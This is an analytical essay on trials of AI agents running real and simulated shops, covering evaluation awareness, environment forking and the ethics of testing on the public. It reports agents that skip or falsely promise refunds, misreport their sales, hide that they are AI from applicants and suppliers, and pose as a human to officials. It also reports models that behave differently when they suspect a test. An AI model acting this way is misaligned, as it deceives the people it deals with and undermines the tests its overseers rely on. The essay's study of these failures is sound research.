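The office machines are at AI and AI-adjacent companies, where Andon Labs says people usually try to trick each agent several times a day. Andon Labs values this as free safety testing but admits it may "sacrifice some realism". The firm may look for less hostile locations if models start to recognise how unusual their situation is.

How reliable an agent seems depends a lot on how often customers try to trick it. In an office where customers try three tricks a day, an agent that gives in to one in 50 will make a bad deal about every 17 days. In a hospital lobby where someone tries once a month, the same agent will go just over four years on average before making one.

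People may also be less willing to try to trick an agent when they have to visit its shop in person. *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, an iter.ca blog post about the San Francisco boutique, describes a visitor who considered trying to get Luna to break its rules over the phone. He was the only customer, and it would have been awkward with two employees listening. So the fact that Luna hasn't sold anyone $50,000 of store credit is only weak evidence that it is harder to fool than the office agents.

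Curious visitors create a different problem by making a new business look popular. B1 TV's *În Stockholm a apărut prima cafenea administrată de AI*, a Romanian report based on Agence France-Presse, describes dozens of curious people visiting the café each day. They might have come even if the menu was bad. *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's name after the boutique had been trading for 13 days, acknowledges that novelty brings people in once and that this will not sustain a three-year lease.

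The café's sales fell to fewer than ten purchases on most days. This could be because curiosity about the AI wore off, but a half-empty menu could also have driven customers away. The number of returning customers would be a better measure than total sales, because someone who buys a fifth coffee probably isn't there just to see the AI.

In Anthropic's offices, the novelty of an AI shopkeeper reduced profit because it encouraged staff to press for discounts and free goods. As they lost interest, the shop would have done better even if the agent had stayed the same.

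### Changes and rescues during a trial

The agent did change, though, along with its instructions and tools, so the rise in profits had several possible causes.

Anthropic could have separated the effects of the changes by staggering them across its three cities. It could have introduced the customer database in London in the first month, New York in the third and San Francisco in the fifth. If profits had risen in each city just after the database arrived, Anthropic would have had good reason to credit the database. A rise in all three cities at once would have pointed to another cause.

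Human help makes the results harder to interpret because it removes failures from the accounts. Suppose an agent proposes five bad purchases in a month, each of which would lose $200, and a reviewer stops four of them. The accounts show a loss of $200, but without the reviewer the shop would have lost $1,000. Andon Labs' people stopped the order for $5 MacBooks, so it cost the shop nothing. To judge the agent, testers should record what it tried to do before anyone intervened.

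Even that record would not show exactly how the agent would behave alone, because a reviewer's explanation of why an order is foolish becomes part of the agent's history and may prevent the next mistake.

Employees can also save the agent from its mistakes by ignoring bad instructions, as one of Luna's clerks sometimes does. Fortune reports that Andon Labs guarantees the boutique's workers their pay and full legal protections. Staff whose wages depended on pleasing the agent might carry out more of its bad ideas.

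### What would a human have done?

None of the main trials had a human manager run a similar shop for comparison, so people can interpret the same results in opposite ways. On 12 May 2026, Futurism reported that the café was going "about as well as you'd expect", with only $5,700 in sales and more than $16,000 of its budget gone. Three days later, PYMNTS reported in a headline that business had "boomed".

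Any new café has set-up costs, and its sales are hard to judge without knowing how much a new café on the same street would sell in its first few weeks under a human manager. The boutique also lacks a human comparison. With rent of $7,500 a month and no price tags, a human manager might have lost money too.

Some simulations compare agents with people. In *MerchantBench*, human participants and eight language models ran the same kind of online store, based on 98,843 real product records, for a simulated year. Over 48 runs, the best combination of model and scaffold finished with 27.3% of the humans' average net assets. This shows that people can do far better on the same task, which the real shops' accounts cannot show, but the customers were simulated.

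A real version need not be expensive. Anthropic has two machines in its San Francisco office, so it could let an employee run one with the same budget and suppliers as the agent. The two managers could swap machines every month, in case one is in a better spot. But they would be competing for the same colleagues, some of whom might buy from the agent for fun or from the human out of loyalty.

### Is the boutique a marketing stunt?

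Barmann calls the boutique a stunt and admits that he is doing what Andon Labs wants by writing about it. He also thinks it may foreshadow what happens at ordinary businesses.

Andon Labs gains from attention. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, the company's main business is testing models for the leading developers before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has shared its benchmark results for GPT-5.5 on social media to mock Anthropic. Andon Labs therefore compares its own clients' models, and those clients use the results against each other.

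The founders, quoted in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), reply that AI-run shops are coming regardless. After the dismissal in August, the firm added that people may often work for AI managers, and that studying how such managers fire them is important. Hanna Petersson, of its technical staff, told Agence France-Presse that the firm wants to find the ethical problems before this becomes normal.

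Luna also answers the charge in its text. Someone on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, had asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's. Luna provides no logs, only examples, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that it says no human approved first. Luna's word alone is weak evidence, since it also claimed to have signed the lease.

A shop can be both an advertisement and a source of useful research, and a wish for publicity does not make the incidents untrue. The larger problem is that Andon Labs chooses which incidents to publish. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages, 30 of them absurd, and the firm publishes the ten funniest. The public then sees only absurd messages, although they make up just 0.3% of the total. The firm could reduce this bias by publishing a random sample of messages, or by promising in advance to list every purchase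 above a certain price.

Details also get lost when others retell an incident. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, describes the dismissal as the first known case of an AI manager firing staff. It leaves out that Andon Labs prompted the decision and that people carried it out. Its full title adds "Leading to Financial Losses", which implies that the dismissal caused them, but the shop had been losing money since April.

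### A marketplace that Anthropic ran four times

A trial can involve real belongings and still be carefully controlled. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents traded on behalf of 69 of the company's San Francisco employees. Each person had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained on Slack without consulting them.

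Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Anthropic revealed which one after a survey, and people then exchanged their goods. The agents in that market had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

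The mixed markets are the most informative because who got which model was random. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
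| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so the stronger model gained its user about a fifth of the price of a typical item. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. That alone would be another anecdote, but Opus also got better prices on average.

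Anthropic can attribute the results to the model here with much more confidence than Andon Labs can at the café, because both models traded in the same week, for the same people, with the same belongings. A generous buyer or a desirable snowboard therefore could not consistently favour one of them.

The extra deals call for more caution because agents in a mixed market compete with one another. Opus may have made some of its deals at Haiku's expense, so giving everyone Opus would not necessarily add two deals each. Anthropic also warns that the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus found better opportunities in the first place.

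The experiment provides weaker evidence about instructions, because people chose their own. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and could easily have been due to chance. Assigning instructions at random would have been a fairer test.

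Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Participants' fairness ratings support this, averaging 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. But when 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets ranked their results, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. With so few people, the true share preferring Opus could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%, so the rankings don't rule out that people noticed a difference.

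The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and no goods changed hands in the mixed markets. The agents had no rent to pay or staff to manage. Project Deal is therefore good evidence that a stronger model bargains better, but little evidence of whether that model could keep a shop going for a year.

### Four agents selling T-shirts

A contest in AI Village, a project that lets the public watch AI agents at work, was closer to shopkeeping but had weaker controls. In the summer of 2025, the organisers gave four agents the same goal of opening an online merchandise store and making the most profit. AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, written by one of the contestants, explains that the agents could use an organiser's details when a website required human verification.

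The stores used Printful, which makes products such as T-shirts to order. The organiser checked the Printful accounts and gives the final results in AI Digest's *Holiday*. The last column comes from AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders, organiser's count | Orders, AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 40 |
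| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 0 |

According to the AI summary, Gemini never managed to list a product. The organiser says that Opus had probably misread the Printful page and that o3 believed it had no orders. Anyone relying on the agents' own reports would have got three of the four totals wrong.

All four agents had the same goal over the same few weeks, so the season cannot explain why Opus won, but luck might. Each model had only one store, and Sonnet would have caught up with seven more orders at its average profit per order. The agents also affected one another. For example, o3 published an article debunking a "mystery discount" that Opus had advertised.

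Viewers helped some agents more than others. According to the AI summary, they solved the anti-bot puzzles that blocked Opus and Sonnet, while o3 stayed stuck on one. Opus spent more than 75 minutes trying to create its store before a viewer pointed out that the name was too long. Other viewers gave the agents made-up market news, including a 225% rise in squirrel merchandise stocks, and Gemini switched to squirrel designs. These details are less certain than the profits because the summary contains mistakes about orders.

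Profit also didn't reflect how poorly some of the goods suited customers. Many of the T-shirts came in only one size, and one customer bought an extra-small that they couldn't wear. The contest is good evidence that all four agents could sell something with human help. To rank them, the organisers would need to run several stores per model, keep the agents from seeing one another's stores, and apply the same rule to every agent about when viewers may step in.

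## Can a test be both realistic and repeatable?

Simulation is the cheapest way to give every model several shops. But a model may recognise or suspect that a shop is simulated, and therefore treat its customers differently. Andon Labs calls this simulation awareness, though researchers who study other kinds of test usually call it evaluation awareness.

In Vending-Bench, a simulated customer asked Claude Fable 5 for a refund on a defective item, and the model reasoned that it could skip the payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Petersson showed this passage in his conference talk and called the reasoning fair enough, since nobody would be hurt. He didn't say whether Fable paid the refund.

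A tester can't easily interpret a refusal like this, because the accounts show the same entry whether the shopkeeper is cheating its customers, which is dangerous, or withholding pretend money from a pretend customer, which may be harmless.

Simulation awareness doesn't explain every unpaid refund, though. When Claude Opus 4.6 owed a simulated customer $3.50, it changed its mind several times, reasoning first that every dollar counted and then that answering more emails from her would cost more than the refund. The reasoning that Andon Labs published doesn't mention a simulation. According to Latent Space, the model told her it would pay but never did.

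### How often do models recognise a test?

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that ran Anthropic's first office shop. The rate was 20.6% for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives more detailed figures. It compares real ChatGPT conversations with ordinary tests and with replays. To make a replay, the researchers cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and had a model write a new answer.

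GPT-5.2 produced the answers in all three groups, and the researchers measured its awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed the full text to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the text came from a test. They searched the first copy's reasoning for remarks about its behaviour being evaluated. They also searched for any reasoning about how it was being overseen, which they call metagaming.

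| Source of the text | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for hidden scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The model could identify every cheating test as a test when asked, but it mentioned an evaluation in only 1.2% of cases. It reasoned about oversight in about three-quarters of them. A shop agent may therefore be able to recognise a simulation even if it never writes about one.

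The second copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A simulated shop has fewer of these but may have others, such as wholesalers who always answer by the next morning.

### Does awareness make agents look better or worse?

In an experiment described in the FAR.AI talk, researchers edited a model's written reasoning partway through a test. The model misbehaved in secret more often when they removed passages about being evaluated, and less often when they inserted such passages from another test. The model seems to have behaved better when it suspected it was being checked.

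In Vending-Bench, the effect appears to go the other way. Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs once told the agent in its instructions that it was in a simulation and its actions affected nobody, and the agent behaved even worse. In another variation, Andon Labs told the agent that it would be scored only on how ethical it was, and the misconduct stopped.

These results are consistent with each other if a model responds to what it thinks the test is about. A model that thinks it is being tested for honesty has a reason to be honest, while one that thinks it is playing a business game has only its score to consider, since lying would harm no real people. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to every model's count of lies, because awareness may lower the count for one model and raise it for another.

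Anthropic has also measured how behaviour relates to awareness of being tested in four Claude models, from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8. Petersson summarises its chart as showing that models behave differently the more aware they are. The awareness scores on the chart reach only about 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, so it provides little evidence about models that are certain they are being tested.

### What if an agent thinks a real shop is fake?

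Backlund also worries that a model might mistake a real business for a simulation. Developers train models in many simulations and sometimes tell them that these are real, so a model might stay in "simulation mode" when it runs a real business and treat customers as if they didn't exist. If it then followed Fable's argument against paying a refund, a real customer would lose money.

Models seem capable of such doubts in real settings too. Claude ran one of Andon Labs' radio stations and, while on the air, questioned whether its broadcast was real, according to *Andon labs ai radio companies*, techyes' repost of a press report. In the table above, GPT-5.2 classified about one in 19 real conversations as a test. Williams and colleagues say many of these mistakes involved people informally trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

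Customers at AI companies try out shop agents several times a day, so a real office shop may look more like a test than an ordinary ChatGPT conversation does. A customer could also deliberately try to convince the agent that the shop is a test by saying "this is a test", then ask for a free tungsten cube. One of Latent Space's hosts says he often tells his own agents the same thing to get them to do things.

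An agent that is unsure whether a customer is real can reduce the danger by treating every customer as real, since a needless refund to a simulated customer costs only simulated money.

### How environment forking works

Backlund and Petersson's firm is trying to combine a real shop's history with the repeatability of a simulation. Its method is environment forking, which means copying a real deployment at a chosen moment and continuing the copy in simulation. It works roughly like this, with a made-up request to the San Francisco boutique:

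1. The tester picks a moment, such as 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, just before a customer asks Luna for a 50% discount on candles.
2. The software copies what Luna could read at that moment, including its messages, notes, orders and bank balance.
3. It connects the copy to simulated tools. If the copied agent emails a wholesaler or pays a bill, nothing happens in the real world.
4. The tester sends the copy the customer's request and records what the agent does.
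5. The tester goes back to 10 a.m. and repeats the request, perhaps 25 times.
6. Another model takes over the same copy and gets the same request 25 times.

The real Luna keeps running the shop throughout. Everything before 10 a.m. actually happened, so the agent starts the simulation with months of real history.

Petersson demonstrated this on stage with a copy of the boutique made just before his talk. He asked the copied agent whether it thought it was in a simulation, and it answered that it was running "a very real store". He then demanded that it run a command to delete everything on its computer. The agent refused, but the real shop would have lost nothing if it had obeyed. That is a large advantage over testing the live agent, since few owners would risk their shop's files.

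Forking could also allow a fairer comparison of models than the live shop has. The boutique has run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in turn, so each model had a different season and a different stock of unsold goods. All three could instead start from a copy of the shop made on a single morning, with the same stock and the same unread email.

### One song request, replayed 100 times

Andon Labs used the method to investigate the radio station on which Gemini played "Erika", the best-known marching song of the German army under the Nazis. The company had set up four stations with different models. Barrett Media (2026) reports that it gave each model $20 and told it to build a radio personality and make a profit. After listeners complained, Gemini apologised on air on 6 June 2026 and said the song had slipped through as supposed folk music.

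The firm then went back to the moment of the request and gave it to four models, 25 times each:

| Model | Share of trials in which it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Over 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

The replay shows that Gemini 3.5 Flash often makes this mistake when given this request and history, but 25 trials are too few to give a precise rate. If Gemini played the song in 13 of the 25 trials, its true rate could be from about 33% to 70%.

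The differences between models are much clearer. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused in all 25 trials, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%. But a model with that failure rate would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of playing the song 13 or more times in 25 trials, so luck can hardly explain the gap between Gemini and the two models that refused. Grok's result of at least 23 out of 25 is also hard to explain as an occasional lapse.

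In some trials, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the song had historical baggage and that it needed to be very careful, then played it anyway. So at least some of the failures did not come from missing knowledge, and teaching the model more about military music would probably not have prevented them. Gemini's apology suggested that it had not recognised the song, which may be true of the original broadcast. But the apology came after listeners had explained the song's history, so it is weak evidence of what the model took into account beforehand.

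The replay is also biased because every model inherited a history that Gemini had written, including its presenting style and earlier music choices. Opus might refuse less firmly, or Grok might refuse more often, on a station it had run from the start.

### Does forking hide the simulation?

Petersson says that forking dramatically reduces simulation awareness and that it is "absolutely impossible" for a model to detect the change in the first few turns. That is plausible, because the simulated agent starts with the same text the real agent had at the fork. But he gave no figures, and Andon Labs appears not to have published any.

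The OpenAI study supports the claim for a single turn. A copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones, but each replay in that comparison ended after one new answer. In a forked shop that runs for a simulated month, the agent has many more chances to notice that the shop is simulated. For example, it might order candles by email, receive a delivery confirmation from the simulated wholesaler, and then learn from the real firm's website that the firm has closed. It would then have a reason to suspect a test that it would not have had in a real shop.

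Petersson's question on stage is a poor way to check. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* found that answers to such questions depended so much on the wording that it tried 162 versions. Petersson's rule of thumb is that models that don't suspect a simulation give a vague, philosophical answer, while those that do say "Absolutely." The copied agent instead said confidently that its shop was real. It may have had no suspicions, or months of notes about a real store on Union Street may have made this the most natural answer.

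A better check would compare the forks with the real boutique. Andon Labs could take 100 stretches of text from each, mix them up, and ask a model which are real. If the model is right about half the time, it can't tell them apart. Repeating this with text from one hour, one day and one week after the fork would show how soon the model can tell the difference.

OpenAI's researchers did something similar with coding agents, which, like shopkeepers, depend on tools. They used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, then asked a second model to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. At first, the second model picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood that day, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to live services. With these,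 the second model picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

A shop has equivalents for most of these aids. Old emails show how a wholesaler usually writes, and checkout records show what a normal Saturday looks like. But no database contains a barista's answer to a new question.

More realism does not always change the result. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated tester real instructions, tools and code. Its test sessions then passed for real ones 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the tested models did not cheat significantly more or less often. Awareness of being tested may have had little influence on cheating in those tests, or the sessions may still have been too unrealistic to change it, since about two-thirds failed to pass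 for real.

### Do replays predict what happens next?

A test can look realistic and still give the wrong answer, so it matters more whether its results match what later happens. Williams and colleagues checked this by estimating how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and fixing their estimates before looking at the measurements from its release.

Their replays were good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across several releases, they were right 84% of the time when a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. For the types that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covered, the replays were right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

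However, the replays did only about as well overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They were closer for 11 of the 20 types. They were more useful where something had changed, coming closer in 8 of 11 comparisons.

The largest error involved the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Using histories written by an older model caused much smaller errors, by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That is mildly reassuring about the radio replay, where three models inherited Gemini's history, though a chat is much shorter than a radio station's run.

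Andon Labs could run the same kind of check the next time it replaces a model in the café. Before the change, it would give the new model a few hundred recorded customer emails in forks and measure how often the model grants a discount, refuses a reasonable offer or promises something the café doesn't sell. After three months, it would compare those rates with the model's rates in the real café. The closest check so far is the song, which one version of Gemini played once in reality and another played about half the time in replays.

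### A thousand copies of one shop

Forking works best for a single decision, such as whether to play a song, because no simulated person has to reply. Haggling is harder to replay because the customer's next message depends on the agent's last one, so software has to write it. Simulated customers are politer and more forthcoming than real ones, and after a few rounds the test depends as much on the simulated customer as on the shop's real history.

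Another limit is that even a thousand forks of the boutique would all have the same missing price tags, empty windows and employees. They could show how often Luna would reorder candles in that shop, but not whether it would have avoided the problem in a shop with a different stockroom. A sample of forks from 25 shops would be more informative than 1,000 forks from one.

Andon Labs' own platform, Pion, may soon produce more histories, now that outside users can join its waiting list. The Russian-language technology site iXBT.com (2026) reports that Pion gives agents a secure terminal, email, a telephone, a browser and bank access. The owner sets a general direction and can step in at any level, while an agent called Andonos supervises the others and reports back. Andon Labs acknowledges that the projects running on Pion are still losing money.

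Some teams can get grants to test the platform. Andon Labs could require grant recipients to let it fork the business, and could choose by coin toss which model runs it at first. That would give the firm shops that other people had planned, in places it did not choose. The shops still wouldn't be typical, because owners who join a waiting list are presumably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

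### What would other kinds of trial cost?

Forking is cheap because it needs no extra rent, but it can't show how much a model would earn from real customers over a year. Other designs could be used to study that or related questions. The costs below are rough estimates based on the San Francisco boutique's bills, excluding stock.

| Design | Cost | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forks of a real shop | Tokens and programmers' time | What would each model do in this situation, and how often? |
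| 32 matched boutiques, half with each of two models | $3.3 million for six months | Which model makes more money? |
| An agent advises and a manager decides | Tokens and a few hours of the manager's time each week | How good are the agent's individual decisions? |
| One boutique with a human manager | About $17,000 a month | Could a person make this kind of shop pay? |

The monthly figure of $17,000 covers $7,500 in rent, about $5,340 to staff the shop with one person during opening hours, and tokens. According to a chart in Petersson's talk, the boutique used $15,744 in tokens between 4 March and 22 June 2026, or about $4,350 a month. The human-run shop would pay a manager instead, and a full-time manager on $24 an hour would earn about $4,160 a month, so its total would be nearly the same.

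**Matched shops.** The number of shops needed depends on how much their profits vary anyway. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

shops per model = 16 × (s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of profit among similar shops, and d is the difference in profit between models that the tester wants to detect. The rule gives the tester about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If s and d are both $1,500 a month, each model needs 16 shops. If d is $750, each model needs 64.

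Vending machines are more practical for this than 128 boutiques, which nobody is likely to rent. Petersson told Latent Space that most AI labs now have a vending machine with its own copy of Claudius. There are too few labs for 16 machines per model, but each machine could switch between models on a random schedule. Comparing models on the same machine removes the differences between locations, which should make s much smaller. The result would apply to snack sales in AI labs' offices, but not necessarily to a café.

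In an advice-only trial, an agent reads everything a shop's manager reads and recommends what to order, charge or answer, but can't act. The manager should write down each decision before seeing the recommendation, so that the agent doesn't influence it. With 20 decisions a week, a six-month trial would produce 520 pairs of decisions and recommendations to compare.

A manager would immediately reject an order of 120 eggs for a café without a stove, so the mistake would cost nothing. Other disagreements, such as whether to open at seven or at nine, can't be settled without trying both options. Where the possible loss is small, the manager could toss a coin to decide whose plan to follow, and compare the results over many such cases.

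An advice-only trial would not show how an agent copes with its own mistakes, since the manager prevents most of them. It also conflicts with Andon Labs' vision, which Petersson, quoted in Observer, describes as automating every part of an organisation and learning from the parts that fail. The trial would miss those failures if they appear only when nobody is checking. It could still be a sensible first stage, because an agent that gives bad advice for six months is not ready to act alone.

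Giving a person the same budget to run a shop on a similar street would help show whether the boutique's losses come from Luna or from the business itself. If the human-run shop also lost $10,000 a month, the losses would be much weaker evidence against Luna. But a single pair of shops can't separate the effect of the manager from the effect of the street, and one talented shopkeeper could make any agent look bad by comparison.

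In a cheaper version using a fork, Andon Labs could give an experienced shopkeeper a copy of Luna's inbox, accounts and staff schedule from a particular Monday and ask them to run the shop for a simulated week. Several shopkeepers and several models could start from the same Monday for little more than the shopkeepers' wages. The shopkeepers would also know it was a simulation, and might take risks with pretend money that they wouldn't take with their own. A bonus based on the final balance would make them more careful, but it might also tempt them to skip a simulated customer's refund.

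## Is it justified to test on real customers and workers?

Some of an AI shopkeeper's mistakes in the live shop harm other people, whereas running a copy of the boutique for a simulated week risks only pretend money. The Next Web describes two doctors who tried to buy mugs at the shop in June 2026, when Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the clerk to take a payment. They then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Its payment links failed, it sometimes didn't reply, and the mugs arrived broken.

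That is a small harm, and a badly run human shop might have caused it too. But Andon Labs opened the shop partly to find out how an agent would fail, so it owes a justification to the people those failures harm.

### The argument for live trials

Andon Labs and Anthropic have both given reasons for running real shops. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Companies will put agents in charge of businesses whether or not anyone tests them in real shops first. Andon Labs' founders, quoted by Observer, say that "this future is coming regardless". Anthropic reasons that an agent needn't be perfect for companies to adopt it, only competitive with people at a lower cost.
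2. Testers can't foresee all of the resulting failures in a simulation. Anthropic calls a real shop "a logical next step" after Vending-Bench.
3. Small trials under close watch reveal these failures at a lower cost than wide deployment would. Andon Labs aims to expose problems "before they can cause widespread harm".
4. Someone should therefore run such trials.

Anthropic also warns that widely deployed agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. An episode like the one in which Claudius claimed to be a person wearing a blazer could then happen in many businesses at once.

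Suppose, for illustration, that a fault costs each shop $1,000 before anyone notices it, and that 10,000 shops are about to adopt the same agent. Without a trial, the fault costs $10 million. A trial that does $1,000 of harm and has a 1% chance of getting the fault fixed in time saves $100,000 on average. This assumes that the trial doesn't bring more shops into the market sooner and that other shops hear about the fault. It also doesn't account for who pays the $1,000.

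### Do the trials hasten what they prepare for?

Andon Labs is helping to bring about AI-run businesses, though these are plausibly coming anyway, since no small firm can stop others from trying. Its Y Combinator profile describes a plan to "launch and scale autonomous organizations". According to Lichtenberg, Petersson advised executives to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of their company alongside the real one, to learn how close they are to being replaced.

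A demonstration can also put people off, since an executive who reads about Luna's losses may decide to wait. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a New York Times report, says Petersson called the boutique proof that businesses shouldn't give AI full control. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. In the example above, if publicity persuaded 100 owners to start a year early and each lost an extra $1,000 to agents' errors, the $100,000 saving would disappear.

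Pion, the platform Andon Labs has opened to outside users, is harder to defend on these grounds than the boutique. Slashdot quotes the firm as saying that Pion will allow many more experiments than it could run itself. But an experiment helps other people only if someone watches it and reports what went wrong, and an owner who joins Pion to make money has little reason to do either. Andon Labs could make reporting failures a condition of access. Without something like that, the case for a few closely watched trials doesn't extend to Pion.

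### When does a trial need strangers?

There is good evidence that simulations miss failures, but it doesn't justify exposing just anyone to an agent. The first phase of Project Vend had only Anthropic's own staff as customers, and it still uncovered the reckless discounts and the blazer episode. No outside supplier or official had to deal with the results.

Other problems, such as a delivery when nobody was there, arose at the café because it dealt with outside firms, and those firms bore some of the consequences. A cautious tester would let an agent write to strangers only after trials with willing insiders no longer revealed serious failures.

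Andon Labs went from simulation to office fridges and then to shops, but it moved quickly. The boutique opened about four months after Anthropic reported that its vending agents still needed a great deal of human support.

### Do the lessons reach anyone?

Andon Labs publishes more about its agents' failures than most companies would about their own products. Its 2025 report names the models and includes long conversations, and Pirate Wires mentions a detailed write-up of the August dismissal. Developers also benefit when the firm adds a failure to Vending-Bench.

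To decide how much to spend on preventing each failure, someone planning another AI-run shop would also need the agent's full instructions, a count of how often each situation arose, and a list of the mistakes that people stopped.

Andon Labs also seems to have been slow to apply one of its own lessons. The firm's post *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how its office agent, Bengt, hired a man to assemble a gym. Bengt phoned him with instructions and watched him through a camera, but didn't tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. Andon Labs wrote that it would make sure Bengt disclosed both next time.

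The post describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document about how the model should behave, as recent, so the post was probably published before Luna finished hiring for the April opening. If so, Andon Labs had already recognised the problem when Luna didn't tell some applicants that it was an AI. The firm may have wanted to see what Luna would do without being told. But it had already learned from Bengt that an agent might hide what it was, and this time job applicants bore the consequences.

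### Who bears the harm?

Applicants had the strongest complaint about disclosure. The Next Web quotes Luna's explanation that mentioning the AI in a job listing would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". That is a reason to tell them, because people need to know facts that would change their decision to apply. Mona's openness in Stockholm didn't leave the café short of applicants.

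The man who assembled the gym didn't mind afterwards. He had guessed from the voice that he was talking to a bot, and he earned ten times the minimum wage. His reaction suggests that the test did him little harm, but it doesn't count as consent because it came after the work. It is also unclear from the post whether he had guessed that he was on camera.

Employees knew who their manager was, and one told the New York Times, according to Entrepreneur, that Luna was probably the most lenient boss she had ever had. But Luna also posted an employee's salary in a Slack channel that others could read, and often wrote to staff late at night and at weekends. Andon Labs' researchers evaluate the messages between Luna and its staff, which helps them catch mistakes but also means that when an employee tells Luna about an illness, the researchers see it too.

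Suppliers had less choice. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna didn't introduce itself as an AI to suppliers either, although its press release identified it as one. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues that experiments like the café "steal time from people" who never opted in. He compares them with AI Village, whose agents angered the programmer Rob Pike by sending him an unsolicited thank-you email. He thinks it's worse to make suppliers correct an agent's orders, or to send the police a drawing of a street the agent has never seen.

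A supplier does get paid for the canned tomatoes, and human customers also change their orders. Preventing the agent's mistakes may take at least as much time as they waste. If one email in 20 contains a mistake that wastes ten minutes of a supplier's time, and a reviewer needs one minute per email, Andon Labs would spend 20 minutes to save the supplier ten. Review is still fairer, because it shifts the burden to the firm that chose to run the experiment and will benefit from the results.

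According to Observer, when Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it posed as an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give a human priority. Deceiving officials this way is worse than making a mistake. It put the employee at risk and might have pushed Mona's application ahead of other people's.

### What do the safeguards cover?

Andon Labs has used several safeguards, though not all in every trial. Each makes a trial safer, but most also make it less like a business that an agent runs alone.

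| Safeguard | What can still go wrong | What the trial can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs employs the staff and guarantees their pay | Late-night messages, or unfair treatment of applicants and contractors | How people act when an agent controls their income |
| A person approves significant purchases | Cheap mistakes, such as the 1,000 toilet-seat covers Luna ordered | How much the agent would lose alone |
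| Other models monitor the agent | Harm that occurs before anyone reads the warning | Little, unless the agent changes its behaviour because of the monitoring |
| A person reviews outgoing email | Mistakes the reviewer can't spot, such as a delivery time when nobody is in | How the agent deals with the results of a bad email |

In 2025, email review stopped an office agent from contacting MIT about algorithms. At the café, the messages headed "EMERGENCY" and the emails in employees' names still reached outsiders. Either nobody reviewed them before they were sent, or the reviewers let them through.

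Monitoring will also get harder as the trials grow. Andon Labs could read almost every customer conversation in 2025 only because it had so few machines.

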